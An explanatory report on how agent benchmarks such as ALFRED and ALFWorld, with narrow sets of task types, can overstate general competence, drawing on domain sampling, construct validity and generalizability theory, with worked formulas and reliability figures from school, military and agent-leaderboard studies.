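# Narrow Task Vocabularies in Agent Benchmarks and the Competence They Overstate

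## What agent benchmarks test and what their scores are taken to mean

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding whether an AI agent has completed each one. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents and track progress over time, and they usually report the result as the percentage of tasks completed. Developers, buyers and policymakers treat that percentage as a guide to what agents can do. Many benchmarks cover only a few kinds of task, but people often use the scores to draw conclusions about general ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists this narrowness as one cause of an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests and in real settings.

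In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting in an environment and observing the results. The environment can be a web browser, a folder of source code, or a simulated or real kitchen. An agent's actions change what it faces next. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with passive tasks such as labelling photographs, where each picture is independent of the last answer. Because an early mistake can ruin every later step, and a capable agent may notice the mistake and recover, a list of questions and an answer key are not enough to test an agent.

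### From attempts to a score

Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*, introduced a benchmark of household chores in simulated rooms, and one of its tasks shows how an attempt runs. The agent receives an instruction, for example to put a hot slice of potato on the counter, and an image of the room from its own viewpoint. It chooses an action, such as a step forward. The simulator carries out the action and returns a new image, and the agent chooses again. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *OPEx*, write the attempt as a sequence

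V₀, a₀, V₁, a₁, …, V_T

where V_t is what the agent observes at step t and a_t is the action it then takes. The expert demonstrations that come with ALFRED average 50 steps. An agent gets more room than that: the simulator ends an attempt after 1,000 steps, or after more than ten failed actions such as walking into a wall.

At the end, a success check decides whether the attempt counts. In the potato task, a piece of code inspects the simulated room and returns 1 if any slice of potato is hot and rests on any counter, and 0 otherwise. The agent's route does not affect this result, although Shridhar and colleagues also publish scores that give partial credit or penalise detours. Checks on office software work the same way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that announces it has booked a flight. The announcement does not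 prove that the reservation exists, so the check looks for it in the airline's database.

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers make it an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, tracks what has happened and turns the model's output into actions. Shi and colleagues built one for ALFRED in which a language model splits the instruction into subtasks, a second model describes the surroundings in words, and a third picks from a library of ready-made skills such as "navigate to object". Ordinary code then converts each skill into single movements. Some of that code reflects its designers' knowledge of the chores. For instance, one rule sends the agent to the four corners of a room first when it begins to explore, and another records where the agent sliced something so that it can find the place again. The resulting score therefore measures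 the model and scaffold together, which is also how Anthropic defines the evaluation of an agent.

Going from single attempts to a success rate is mostly averaging. Models do not behave identically on every run, so evaluators often give an agent several trials at each task. If pᵢ is the share of trials in which it completes task i, and there are N tasks, then

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

A success rate over repeated trials can measure how often an agent succeeds at least once or how often it succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent trials will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but in all three only about 42% of the time. Anthropic recommends the first measure where a single good solution is enough, and the second where customers depend on the agent.

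### Seven chores, 25,743 instructions

ALFRED contains seven task types, each defined by its goal structure. In three of them, the agent heats, cools or cleans an object and then puts it somewhere. In another three, it moves an object as it is, moves two of the same kind, or puts an object into a container and moves the container. In the seventh, it examines an object under a lamp.

A task instance is a task type with its particulars filled in. In ALFRED, the particulars are the object, its destination, the room and, for container tasks, the container. "Heat a potato and put it on the counter top in kitchen 8" is an instance. ALFRED has 58 object classes, 26 receptacle classes and 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. With seven task types, that gives about 1.27 million combinations, not counting the choice of container. Many are impossible because,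 for example, a bathroom has no microwave. Even so, the number of possible instances clearly does not limit the benchmark's size.

Shridhar and colleagues kept 2,685 combinations. They generated three demonstrations of each, with the agent and objects starting in different places, and paid at least three people per demonstration to write instructions for it in their own words.

| What varies | Count in ALFRED |
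|---|---|
| Goal structure (task type) | 7 |
| Object, destination, room, container | 2,685 |
| Starting positions | 8,055 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25,743 |

On average, each type accounts for nearly 3,700 of the 25,743 instructions. The variety within types is real, since an agent has to find its way around unfamiliar rooms, recognise an apple in any of 30 visual variants and understand people who call the same cloth a rag or a towel. But none of this adds a new kind of goal, and a reader can't tell that from the total alone.

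A benchmark's task vocabulary is the set of task types it contains, along with the actions or tools needed to solve them. ALFRED's agent has 13 actions: five that move it or turn its view, seven that manipulate objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off and slice), and one that ends the attempt. The manipulations are simpler than their names suggest. Deitke and colleagues explain that the benchmark leaves out the mechanics of grasping, so "pick up" works whenever the agent is looking at the object from close enough. The simulated bathrooms contain towels, but no agent can fold one with these actions, and no task requires it.

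The number of task types in a benchmark depends partly on convention. Six of ALFRED's seven types end with putting something down, so they could be counted as variations on a single chore, but heating a potato and heating a mug could also be counted as separate types. A safer test is whether a new task requires something that no listed task required, which can't be determined from the number of types.

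A text version of the benchmark, ALFWorld, is now the more common of the two in work on language models.

That is an impression, not a count, but it was still in regular use in late 2026. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the images with written descriptions and the small movements with typed commands such as "heat" and "go to", which each stand for several physical steps. It left out slicing and movable containers, which reduced the seven task types to six. It has 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in rooms the agent has not seen. The total is 3,827, which *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, gives as the size of the benchmark.

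The 134 tasks also show what the average conceals. Cleaning tasks make up 31 of them and two-object tasks 17, so cleaning counts for almost twice as much in the final score. Written by type, the score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆p₆

where p is now the success rate on a type and w is that type's share of the test. The builders set the weights, and household life need not agree with them. A type that is missing from the list has a weight of zero, so an agent's performance on it, good or bad, cannot move the score at all.

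### What people conclude from the number

If an agent completes 90% of the 134 tasks, the narrowest claim is that it succeeds on these tasks, under these conditions, about nine times in ten. A broader claim is that it would do about as well on new instances of the same six types, with other objects in other kitchens. The broadest is that it would succeed at new types of household task, such as folding a towel or unblocking a sink.

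*New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, separates the two more modest claims. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need a wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are themselves a selection from that universe. Test theorists call this approach domain sampling. The wider margin accounts only for uncertainty about similar questions, so if a benchmark tests heating and cleaning, the margin covers more tasks of those kinds but not laundry.

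The boldest claim is about open-ended competence, the ability to do kinds of tasks that nobody listed in advance. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) provides a useful scale of generalization for judging this claim. Local generalization is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, within a known set of tasks. Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks and environments, including situations the system's makers could not foresee, such as a robot making coffee in a random kitchen. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks across domains. Handling new instances of ALFWorld's six task types requires local generalization. Doing an unfamiliar chore requires broad generalization, and doing an unfamiliar line of work requires something closer to extreme generalization.

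Benchmark labels make it easy to confuse new settings with new kinds of task. ALFWorld's "unseen" set has 134 tasks, and Shridhar and colleagues describe it as a measure of "out-of-distribution generalization". The rooms are new, but all six task types appear in the training set, the rarest of them 308 times. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports ALFWorld results in columns headed "ID" and "OOD", for in and out of distribution, and describes the benchmark as a test of long-horizon planning. That description fits the chores, but a reader could easily take a good "OOD" score as evidence of planning ability on tasks of any kind.

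A task type may be familiar to an agent even if its language model never trained on the benchmark. Shi and colleagues collected worked examples from ten training episodes of each of ALFRED's seven task types, and their scaffold shows the planner the examples most similar to its current task. Under Chollet's stricter standard, a system generalizes only when it handles situations that are new to both the system and its developers, and a developer who has read the list of task types can prepare for each one.

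People infer general ability from a benchmark score partly because the same kind of inference works for humans. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which will also serve for other things. A machine may instead have acquired its skill through vast practice or from rules that a programmer supplied, in which case the skill alone is much weaker evidence of general ability.

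The history of benchmarking has also encouraged this habit. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces modern benchmarks to shared tests of the 1980s in speech recognition and machine translation, which closely resembled the jobs their sponsors wanted done. Later benchmarks kept the shared data and the single score but were meant to measure much vaguer abilities, such as "language understanding". Raji and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, which is roughly whether a test measures the ability people say it measures.

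Still, some inference beyond the list is unavoidable, because nobody can test an agent on every task it might meet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's observation that the possible behaviours of widely deployed agents far outnumber those that researchers can check by hand. The inference is also plausible, since finding things, keeping track of what has changed and recovering from errors are useful in nearly any chore, and an agent that does them well in six types of task may well do so in a seventh. The question is when success on the listed tasks is good evidence of success on unlisted types.

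A benchmark score can overstate or understate an agent's competence. It overstates the competence of an agent that has mastered the six chores and little else. It may understate competence because an agent gets no credit for skills outside the vocabulary, and may lose credit inside it for reasons that have little to do with competence. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designer had planned for, which the check marked as a failure. Other tasks ask for a program without saying where to save it, then fail any agent that doesn't save it in the one location the check covers.

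## What test theory allows one to infer from a sample of tasks

A teacher who gives a pupil an arithmetic test of 40 sums wants to infer how well the pupil does at sums of that sort, at arithmetic, or perhaps at mathematics. In the 1950s and 1960s, test theorists worked out when such inferences are sound. Much of their answer also applies to machines, because it depends more on how the tasks were chosen than on who attempts them.

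### Drawing tasks from a domain

In 1957 the psychologist Robert Tryon treated a test as a sample from a larger domain of behaviour, and Jum Nunnally later taught the idea as domain sampling in his textbook *Psychometric Theory*. To use it, an evaluator first defines the target domain, the whole range of tasks the conclusion is supposed to cover. The evaluator then draws tasks at random from a sampling frame, a list of possible tasks.

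If a robot can do exactly 500 of the 1,000 household chores on a list, and an evaluator draws 100 chores from the list at random, the expected number of successes is 50. The evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand which chores are hard, or why.

The general case is hardly more complicated. Let the domain contain K tasks, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the agent's chance of success on each. Its average over the whole domain is

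U = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K.

A random draw picks each task with probability 1/K, so the expected success rate on one drawn task is p₁/K + p₂/K + … + p_K/K, which equals U. The average over any number of such draws therefore also has expected value U. The average from a single sample can be above or below U, but it is not biased in either direction, and it is usually closer to U in large samples than in small ones.

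Test theorists call U the universe score. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced the term to replace the older idea that each person has one "true score" that a test measures with some error. *Theory of Generalizability* (Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, 1963) recast reliability as the question of how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations. Its result requires a random sample from that universe, but the observations need not be equivalent, so the universe may include tasks of varying difficulty and of quite different kinds.

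The universe also includes the conditions of testing. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, review the field that grew out of this work and quote its 1972 definition of the universe score as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". A different examiner, day or test form could often have been used instead, and the theory calls each of these a facet. In one study they describe, two interviewers questioned 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Disagreement between the interviewers over particular survivors contributed about as much variation to the ratings as real differences among the survivors did. For a robot, the facets might include the lighting, the object, the operator who sets up the scene, and the type of task.

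Cronbach's group spoke of universe scores, in the plural, because different users of a test generalize to different universes. Suppose the evaluator's list holds only 400 of the 1,000 chores, and all 400 involve picking up a rigid object and putting it somewhere. If the robot can do 380 of them, a random sample from the list will show a success rate of about 95%, which is a good estimate of the universe score for the 400. The robot's rate over all 1,000 chores is still 50%, and drawing more chores from the list will only make the evaluator more confident in the 95% figure.

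In generalizability theory, an investigator fixes a facet by restricting it to certain values and generalizing only over the other facets. In ALFWorld, the objects and rooms vary from task to task, but the six task types are fixed. The score can therefore estimate success across objects and rooms for those six types. Reading the score as an estimate for all types of household task wrongly assumes that the six types were randomly sampled.

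### Abilities that nobody can list

One could try to list household chores, but many benchmark claims concern something vaguer, such as planning or reasoning. A list of tasks is not enough to support these claims, because someone must first say which tasks require the ability. In 1955 Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave psychologists a way to think about tests of attributes that nobody can observe directly, which they called constructs. To show that a test measures a construct, a researcher needs a theory of how the construct should show up, for instance which other scores should rise with it and which groups should differ, and then has to check whether the test results match the theory. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct.

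Samuel Messick distinguished two ways a test can fall short. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to that ability. A planning test made up of chores for a lone agent with no deadline underrepresents planning, since people also plan around deadlines and other people. If the same test fails an agent for phrasing a command in a way the simulator doesn't accept, it adds irrelevant variance. Better instructions or a simulator that accepts more phrasings might remove that variance, but the test would still underrepresent planning.

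A narrow task vocabulary is a clear case of underrepresentation, and running more trials won't reveal it. An agent could score 95% on both Monday and Friday, with every success genuine, even though the test included no tasks with deadlines.

Researchers nevertheless find it easier to check whether a score is consistent than what it means. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, repeats three reasons that other theorists had offered for this. The mathematics of measurement error is rigorous, the error can be estimated from the test data alone, and estimating it requires little subjective judgement. All three apply to agent benchmarks, where an evaluator can rerun 134 tasks overnight but needs new evidence to learn whether they represent housework. Kane compares research of this kind, when done without a plan, to a pilot who is flying fast but has lost the radio and compass,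 and so can't tell whether the plane is on course.

### One robot score, link by link

Kane proposes that the interpretation of a score should guide its validation. A reader who draws a conclusion from a score has made an argument, usually without writing it down, and each step depends on assumptions. Validation means writing out the steps and testing the doubtful ones. Kane's main example is an algebra test used to decide whether new college students may take calculus. This use assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the algebra calculus requires, and that the pass mark is set at the right level. It also assumes that the remedial course for students who fail teaches them what they lack. This last assumption has little to do with the test and is easy to overlook.

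The argument now usually has four links: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. For example, a hypothetical household robot makes 200 attempts over several weeks to pick up rigid objects and put them on shelves, on tables or in drawers, and it succeeds in 190. Its developer reports a 95% success rate, and a care home is deciding whether to buy one to help with the housework.

Scoring converts what happened into a number, and it assumes that the success check counted the right things. If the check accepted a cup balanced on the edge of a drawer, or if an operator restarted attempts that began badly and didn't disclose it, the 95% is wrong however it is interpreted.

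Generalization is the inference from the results of the 200 attempts to the universe score for tasks of this sort, with other cups, shelves and afternoons. Kane points out how readily people make this inference. We say that John got a 60 on the placement test, and leave out that he took it on May 6 in auditorium B and that Professor Jones marked it, because we assume that none of this matters. Such conditions might matter for the robot. If every attempt took place on one table under one lamp, the developer has no evidence about other tables and lamps. The developer can close this gap by ordinary sampling, with more objects and rooms.

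Extrapolation is the inference from picking up and putting down to housework, and it is the one that fails when the task vocabulary is narrow. Kane defines it as drawing conclusions about behaviour that differs from the tested behaviour in potentially important ways. It requires a reason to think that the tested and untested tasks resemble each other or draw on the same processes. There is good reason to think so for clearing a table, which is mostly picking up and putting down. But making a bed means handling cloth that changes shape as the robot pulls it, and mopping means pressing on a surface for minutes at a time. The 200 attempts include neither, so the developer would need other evidence, perhaps from how the robot was trained or from a trial with sheets.

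The decision step goes from a conclusion about how well the robot does housework to a choice about whether to buy it, and that choice depends on values. A care home may accept that one cup in 20 ends up on the floor, yet refuse any risk of a robot knocking over a resident. Even a sound estimate of how often the robot succeeds can't settle whether to buy it, because a success rate gives all failures the same weight.

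Kane considers hidden assumptions the most dangerous, because faulty logic is comparatively easy to spot and repair. In "The robot scores 95% on household tasks", the test's name implies, without stating it, that the result extends to household tasks outside the test. A reader who learns that the tasks were all picking up and putting down can at least ask whether the robot can make a bed.

### Nobody drew the tasks at random

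These inferences are rigorous only when the tasks are drawn at random, which rarely happens. The psychologist Jane Loevinger argued in 1965 that the members of a statistical population must, in principle, be possible to list, and she saw no rule that would generate a list of all possible tests. If there is no such list, tests cannot be drawn from it at random, and formulas that assume a random draw do not apply.

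Kane concedes most of this. Testers rarely draw a random sample from the universe they care about, so Kane finds no sharp line between generalization and extrapolation. When a robot that has opened 20 kinds of drawer meets a sliding cupboard door, one can argue that it is generalizing or that it is extrapolating.

*Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (McDonald, 2003) defends the domain as a reasonable basis for most of test theory, but sets conditions on its use. There must be a rule for which items belong to the domain, and it must be possible to keep writing new ones. A test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies fails the second condition because it can have only nine questions. McDonald suggests that Haydn's 104 symphonies may be close enough to an infinite domain. Even with a clear rule, writing items is not like drawing people at random from a population. McDonald conjectures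 that item writers commonly write their best items first, and that later items fit the domain less clearly and start to form their own groups.

McDonald also offers a way to do without a representative sample. If the items all reflect a single underlying attribute, one can estimate that attribute from any reasonable set of them. A statistical model can test whether items reflect a single attribute, but only for items that somebody has written. Six types of chore might fit such a model very well without showing whether bed-making reflects the same attribute.

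For agent benchmarks, Loevinger's objection is much stronger against task types than against task instances. ALFRED's objects, receptacles and rooms are all known, so an evaluator could list the combinations, remove the impossible ones and draw at random from the rest. The domain-sampling assumption would then more or less hold within a type. But there is no comparable list of household task types. ALFRED's designers sensibly chose seven that their simulator could support, but those seven are not a random sample of household task types.

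Cornfield and Tukey (1956) had offered an answer of sorts nine years before Loevinger wrote, in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, a mathematical paper on the analysis of experiments. They consider a geneticist whose fruit flies all belong to one race of one species, so no statistical conclusion can extend beyond that race. The geneticist will nonetheless extend the finding to the whole species, to all fruit flies or to a larger group of insects, and will often be wise to do so. Cornfield and Tukey compare this to crossing a river by way of an island. The geneticist uses statistics to get from the near bank to the island, and knowledge of the subject to get from the island to the far bank.

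On this view, an evaluator can accept Loevinger's point and still learn something from a test. The evaluator infers statistically from the sample to similar tasks, then uses what is known about robots, language models and chores to argue from those to other tasks. This doesn't make the second step any safer. A geneticist generalizing from one species to another can rely on common ancestry and a great deal of physiology. For a household robot, the argument would have to go skill by skill, because finding the linen cupboard is much like finding the mug cupboard, but gripping a sheet is unlike gripping a mug. The argument is harder still for an agent built on a language model, because its developers often cannot say which of its skills a given success depended on.

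An evaluator's choice of tasks affects how much of the inference rests on statistics and how much on argument from knowledge of the subject. With a budget of 134 tasks, an evaluator could test six types about 22 times each, or 67 types twice each. The second plan provides little information about any one type, but it leaves less of the inference to argument. Cornfield and Tukey thought such a trade often worth making, particularly where knowledge of the subject is weak.

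Jessica (2024), in *Two spans of the bridge of inference*, a statistics blog post that reproduces the passage, observes that experimenters often concentrate on threats to the statistical inference, the near span, and treat the far span informally. A commenter on the post gives the example of a psychology paper whose title announced that women are more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, although its participants came from an internet survey and one Canadian university. When the commenter complained that the participants represented little beyond themselves, a Harvard psychologist called the criticism absurd, saying that the study had never claimed to generalize to all humans. Benchmark results can be defended in the same way, with a broad claim in the announcement and a narrow one in reply to critics. The commenter suggests asking what one would have to assume for a result to generalize,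 rather than whether it does.

### The argument reaches AI evaluation

Raji and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in AI. Their title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold odd assortments of things, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues compare the museum to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, because researchers had come to treat progress on these as progress in vision or language understanding as a whole. They argue that no dataset can be a general test, because every dataset is finite and comes from a particular time, place and purpose.

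A benchmark's finite size alone does not prove this, since an evaluator can learn a good deal about a thousand chores from a hundred drawn at random, just as pollsters learn about millions of voters from a few thousand. The more serious problem is that "general" names no domain, so there is no sampling frame to draw tasks from and no way to find out what the sample has missed. Raji and colleagues are close to Loevinger on that point, and their objection holds however large the benchmark grows.

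Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, are more permissive. They think building a new test for every claim is impractical, so they ask which claims existing tests can support. Their running example is a system that answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One might conclude that the system can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They call accuracy on the textbook questions, which can be measured directly, a criterion, and expert-level reasoning a construct. The evidence required grows with the distance between the measurement and the claim, so a score of 75% may be enough to support the claim about the textbook but far too little to support the claim about expert-level reasoning.

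They suggest that a reader ask whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, and whether it goes beyond the measured property. If it does, the reader should also ask whether the inference is direct or goes through a construct, as when olympiad success is taken to imply mathematical reasoning, which is then taken to imply success on textbook problems. For the robot, a direct inference might go from putting cups on shelves to putting books on shelves. An indirect one would go from cups to "dexterity" and then to bed-making, so it needs evidence for both steps.

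Even Salaudeen and colleagues' easy case depends on knowledge of the subject. They justify the step to the textbook partly by stating that olympiad problems often involve university techniques, including linear algebra, but the contest sets problems that a student can solve without university mathematics. Their conclusion may still be right, since a system that constructs olympiad proofs can probably manage a textbook exercise, but the reason would be skill at problem-solving rather than shared content. Someone who knew only the percentage, and nothing about the contest, could not tell which of these reasons applied.

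Salaudeen and colleagues also argue in favor of benchmarks, which gave researchers a common standard of progress. When a new architecture or training method improves scores on several benchmarks, it tends to improve performance on a further, real task. This helps developers choose between methods, but it doesn't establish how often a particular agent will succeed at that task, which buyers and regulators usually need to know. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so carry heavier obligations.

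### How much the score leaves open

When the claim is about a success rate, a little algebra shows how much depends on the unseen tasks. Let m be the share of the target domain that lies outside the benchmark's vocabulary. The agent succeeds at a rate s on tasks inside the vocabulary and at an unknown rate q on tasks outside it. Its overall success rate P is the average of the two, each weighted by its share of the domain:

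P = (1 − m)s + mq.

The test gives an estimate of s and no direct information about q. But q is a success rate, so it can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting in those two values gives the limits

(1 − m)s ≤ P ≤ (1 − m)s + m.

In the example of the 1,000 chores, s is 0.95 and 600 chores lie outside the short list, so m is 0.6. The lower limit is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and the upper limit is 0.38 + 0.6 = 0.98. The evaluator knows that the robot can do 380 of the 400 chores on the short list and has no results for the other 600. A robot that can do little except pick things up would score the same 95% as one that can do nearly everything.

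The distance between the limits is exactly m. More trials inside the vocabulary improve the estimate of s but don't change that distance. If any tasks lie outside the vocabulary, P equals s only when q equals s, so a reader who takes the benchmark score as the overall rate assumes that the agent does exactly as well on the untested tasks as on those in the test.

Weaker assumptions about q narrow the range by differing amounts.

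| Assumption about success outside the vocabulary | Overall success, if s = 0.95 and m = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 to 0.98 |
| No better than inside | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| At least half as good as inside, and no better | 0.67 to 0.95 |
| At most 10 percentage points worse than inside, and no better | 0.89 to 0.95 |

The assumption that the agent does no better on unlisted tasks is often reasonable, because developers can practise on the listed ones. It can fail when a benchmark's designers have deliberately collected hard tasks and left out easy ones. It also barely narrows the range for P, since it lowers the upper limit by three points and leaves the lower limit unchanged. Nearly all the narrowing comes from setting a lower limit on q, which requires evidence that the untested tasks draw on abilities the agent has already shown. The direct way to get that evidence is to test the agent on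 some of them. If the robot attempted 30 chores drawn at random from the other 600 and managed 10, q would be about 0.33 and P about 0.58. Thirty is a small sample, but it would reduce the uncertainty about P more than testing the robot on another thousand cups.

Comparisons between agents have the same weakness. Suppose a second robot scores 85% on the short list, ten points behind the first. Because the list covers only 40% of the domain, that lead amounts to four points overall. If the second robot beats the first by at least seven points on the remaining chores, it is better overall, and the benchmark has ranked the two in the wrong order.

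The value of m is almost never known, although the discussion so far has taken it as given. With s at 0.95 and no assumption about q, P lies between 0.76 and 0.96 if m is 0.2, but between about 0.10 and nearly 1 if m is 0.9. To work out m, an evaluator needs a list of the whole target domain, which Loevinger thought nobody could supply, and has to decide how to weight the tasks on it. For example, dishes need putting away every day, while a sink may block once a year. A robot that only handles dishes may cover a good part of the work in a kitchen if each occasion counts equally, but very little if each kind of chore does. Surveys of how people spend their time could give a rough m for housework or for a particular job. Open-ended competence includes kinds of task that no one has yet thought to list, so it cannot be surveyed and any value of m is a guess.

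## How many tasks, and how many kinds of task, a conclusion needs

An evaluator who could draw tasks at random from a full list of the target domain would still have to decide how many to draw, and whether to add more tasks of one kind or more kinds. A few tasks are enough to rank agents if those that do well on one task also do well on the others, but the evaluator needs many if an agent that excels at one task often fails at the next. Evaluators can measure this variation, and work out from it how large a test must be, with generalizability theory, which Cronbach's group developed for tests of people.

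### Splitting a score into its sources

A voluntary science test that the California Assessment Program ran in about 600 schools in 1989–90 illustrates the theory. Pupils spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations, where they worked out which materials conduct electricity, sorted leaves, identified a rock, measured water, and tested samples from a lake to learn why its fish were dying. Three raters marked the answers from each station on a scale from 0 to 4. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed the marks of 120 pupils, and *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) used the same data to explain the method.

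A mark can be high because the pupil is good at science, the task is easy or the rater is generous. It can also be high because of a particular combination of these, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose Ana gets 4 for the rock task and 1 for the leaves task, while Ben gets 1 for the rock and 4 for the leaves. Both pupils average 2.5, and so do both tasks, so all the variation comes from how pupils and tasks are paired. A test with only one of these tasks would put one pupil far ahead of the other.

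The analysis estimates how much each source adds to the variance of a single mark. In California, lasting differences among pupils contributed 0.298 and differences in task difficulty contributed 0.092. The interaction of pupil and task was the largest source, at 0.493, or 48% of the total. Raters added very little because they had training and a detailed scoring guide. The remaining 0.148 combines the three-way interaction of pupil, task and rater with variance from sources the study did not record.

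From these variances one can calculate the generalizability coefficient, which expresses how dependably a test ranks people:

σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(pt)/n_t + σ²(pr)/n_r + σ²(ptr)/(n_t n_r)].

Each σ² is a variance, with p for pupils, t for tasks and r for raters, and the test has n_t tasks and n_r raters. The numerator is the variance of the pupils' universe scores. The other terms in the denominator are variation that could change the pupils' order if the evaluator drew different tasks or raters, and they shrink when scores are averaged over more tasks or raters. Task difficulty does not appear in the formula because a hard task lowers every pupil's mark equally. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the pupils' averages and their universe scores.

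With five tasks and three raters, the California test has a reliability of 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.099 + 0.000 + 0.010), or 0.73. An investigator can also project the reliability for numbers of tasks and raters that nobody has tried, which the theory calls a decision study. Ten tasks and one rater would give 0.82. A single task would give only 0.38, even with unlimited raters.

These figures treat the five stations as a random sample from a larger set of science tasks. If the investigator treats the tasks as fixed instead, the pupil-by-task term moves into the numerator, because skill at identifying rocks, for example, is now part of what the test is meant to measure. Brennan's formulas for that case give the same marks a coefficient of 0.98 rather than 0.73, but the conclusion then applies only to these five tasks.

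### Pupils, sailors and riflemen

Shavelson and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other school tests and on two tests of military work. In all five, the interaction of person and task was the largest source of error.

| Who took the test | Share of variance from person-by-task interaction | Tasks needed for a coefficient of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, hands-on science | 82% | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 15 |
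| Pupils, California science test | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 35 |

The riflemen's tasks all belonged to one job, but they ranged from giving CPR to installing a field telephone and setting up a helicopter landing zone. Someone who did one well might do another badly, so testers could learn little about a rifleman's overall skill from a handful of tasks.

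Advocates of such tests objected that the tasks were not similar enough. Shavelson and colleagues replied that making them more alike might make them less representative of the subject. Even when the tasks were similar, as when pupils had to work out what was inside six electrical "mystery boxes", their success still varied considerably from box to box. Brennan adds that an investigator can raise reliability by making each task a slight modification of the others, but that this lowers validity. A benchmark with a narrow task vocabulary can likewise have a high reliability coefficient because its tasks are so alike.

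Some of the apparent interaction between pupil and task may be day-to-day inconsistency. When 26 pupils repeated two of the science tasks, in May and again in October, the stable pupil-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variance, while the combination of pupil, task and occasion accounted for 59%. Many pupils were better at one task in the spring and at the other in the autumn. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up by the same team, takes up a 1997 warning from Cronbach and three colleagues that the two sources cannot be separated if a test sets each task only once. This is fairly easy to fix with software agents, because an evaluator can reset the environment and run the same task again.

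### The same analysis on agent leaderboards

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking maintained at Princeton University. The leaderboard covers nine benchmarks, 1,117 tasks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The other 13 benchmarks belong to the Harbor Index, a small collection of hard tasks taken from many existing tests.

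Their formula for how reliably one benchmark ranks models is the California formula with models in place of pupils and scaffolds in place of raters:

σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt)/n_t + σ²(ms)/n_s + σ²(mts)/(n_t n_s)].

Here σ²(m) is the variance among models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. σ²(mt) is large when different models are good at different tasks, and σ²(ms) is large when some models gain more than others from a particular scaffold. The last term combines the three-way interaction with random variation between runs, because few combinations of model, task and scaffold were run more than once. Each run either passes or fails, so Hardy and colleagues estimate the variances in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) instead of percentages.

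A buyer usually wants to rank complete systems, each made up of one model in one scaffold. A good scaffold is a real advantage in such a system, so the variance due to scaffolds moves into the numerator of the reliability coefficient. On the nine leaderboard benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Complete systems | Underlying models | Models, with unlimited similar tasks |
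|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA (questions that require several tools) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| USACO (programming contest problems) | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

The last column comes from letting n_t grow without limit in the formula. The two terms divided by n_t vanish, and reliability approaches σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(ms)/n_s]. Only more scaffolds can reduce the remaining error term, σ²(ms)/n_s, and each of these benchmarks had two or three. Across the nine benchmarks, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, would gain 0.005.

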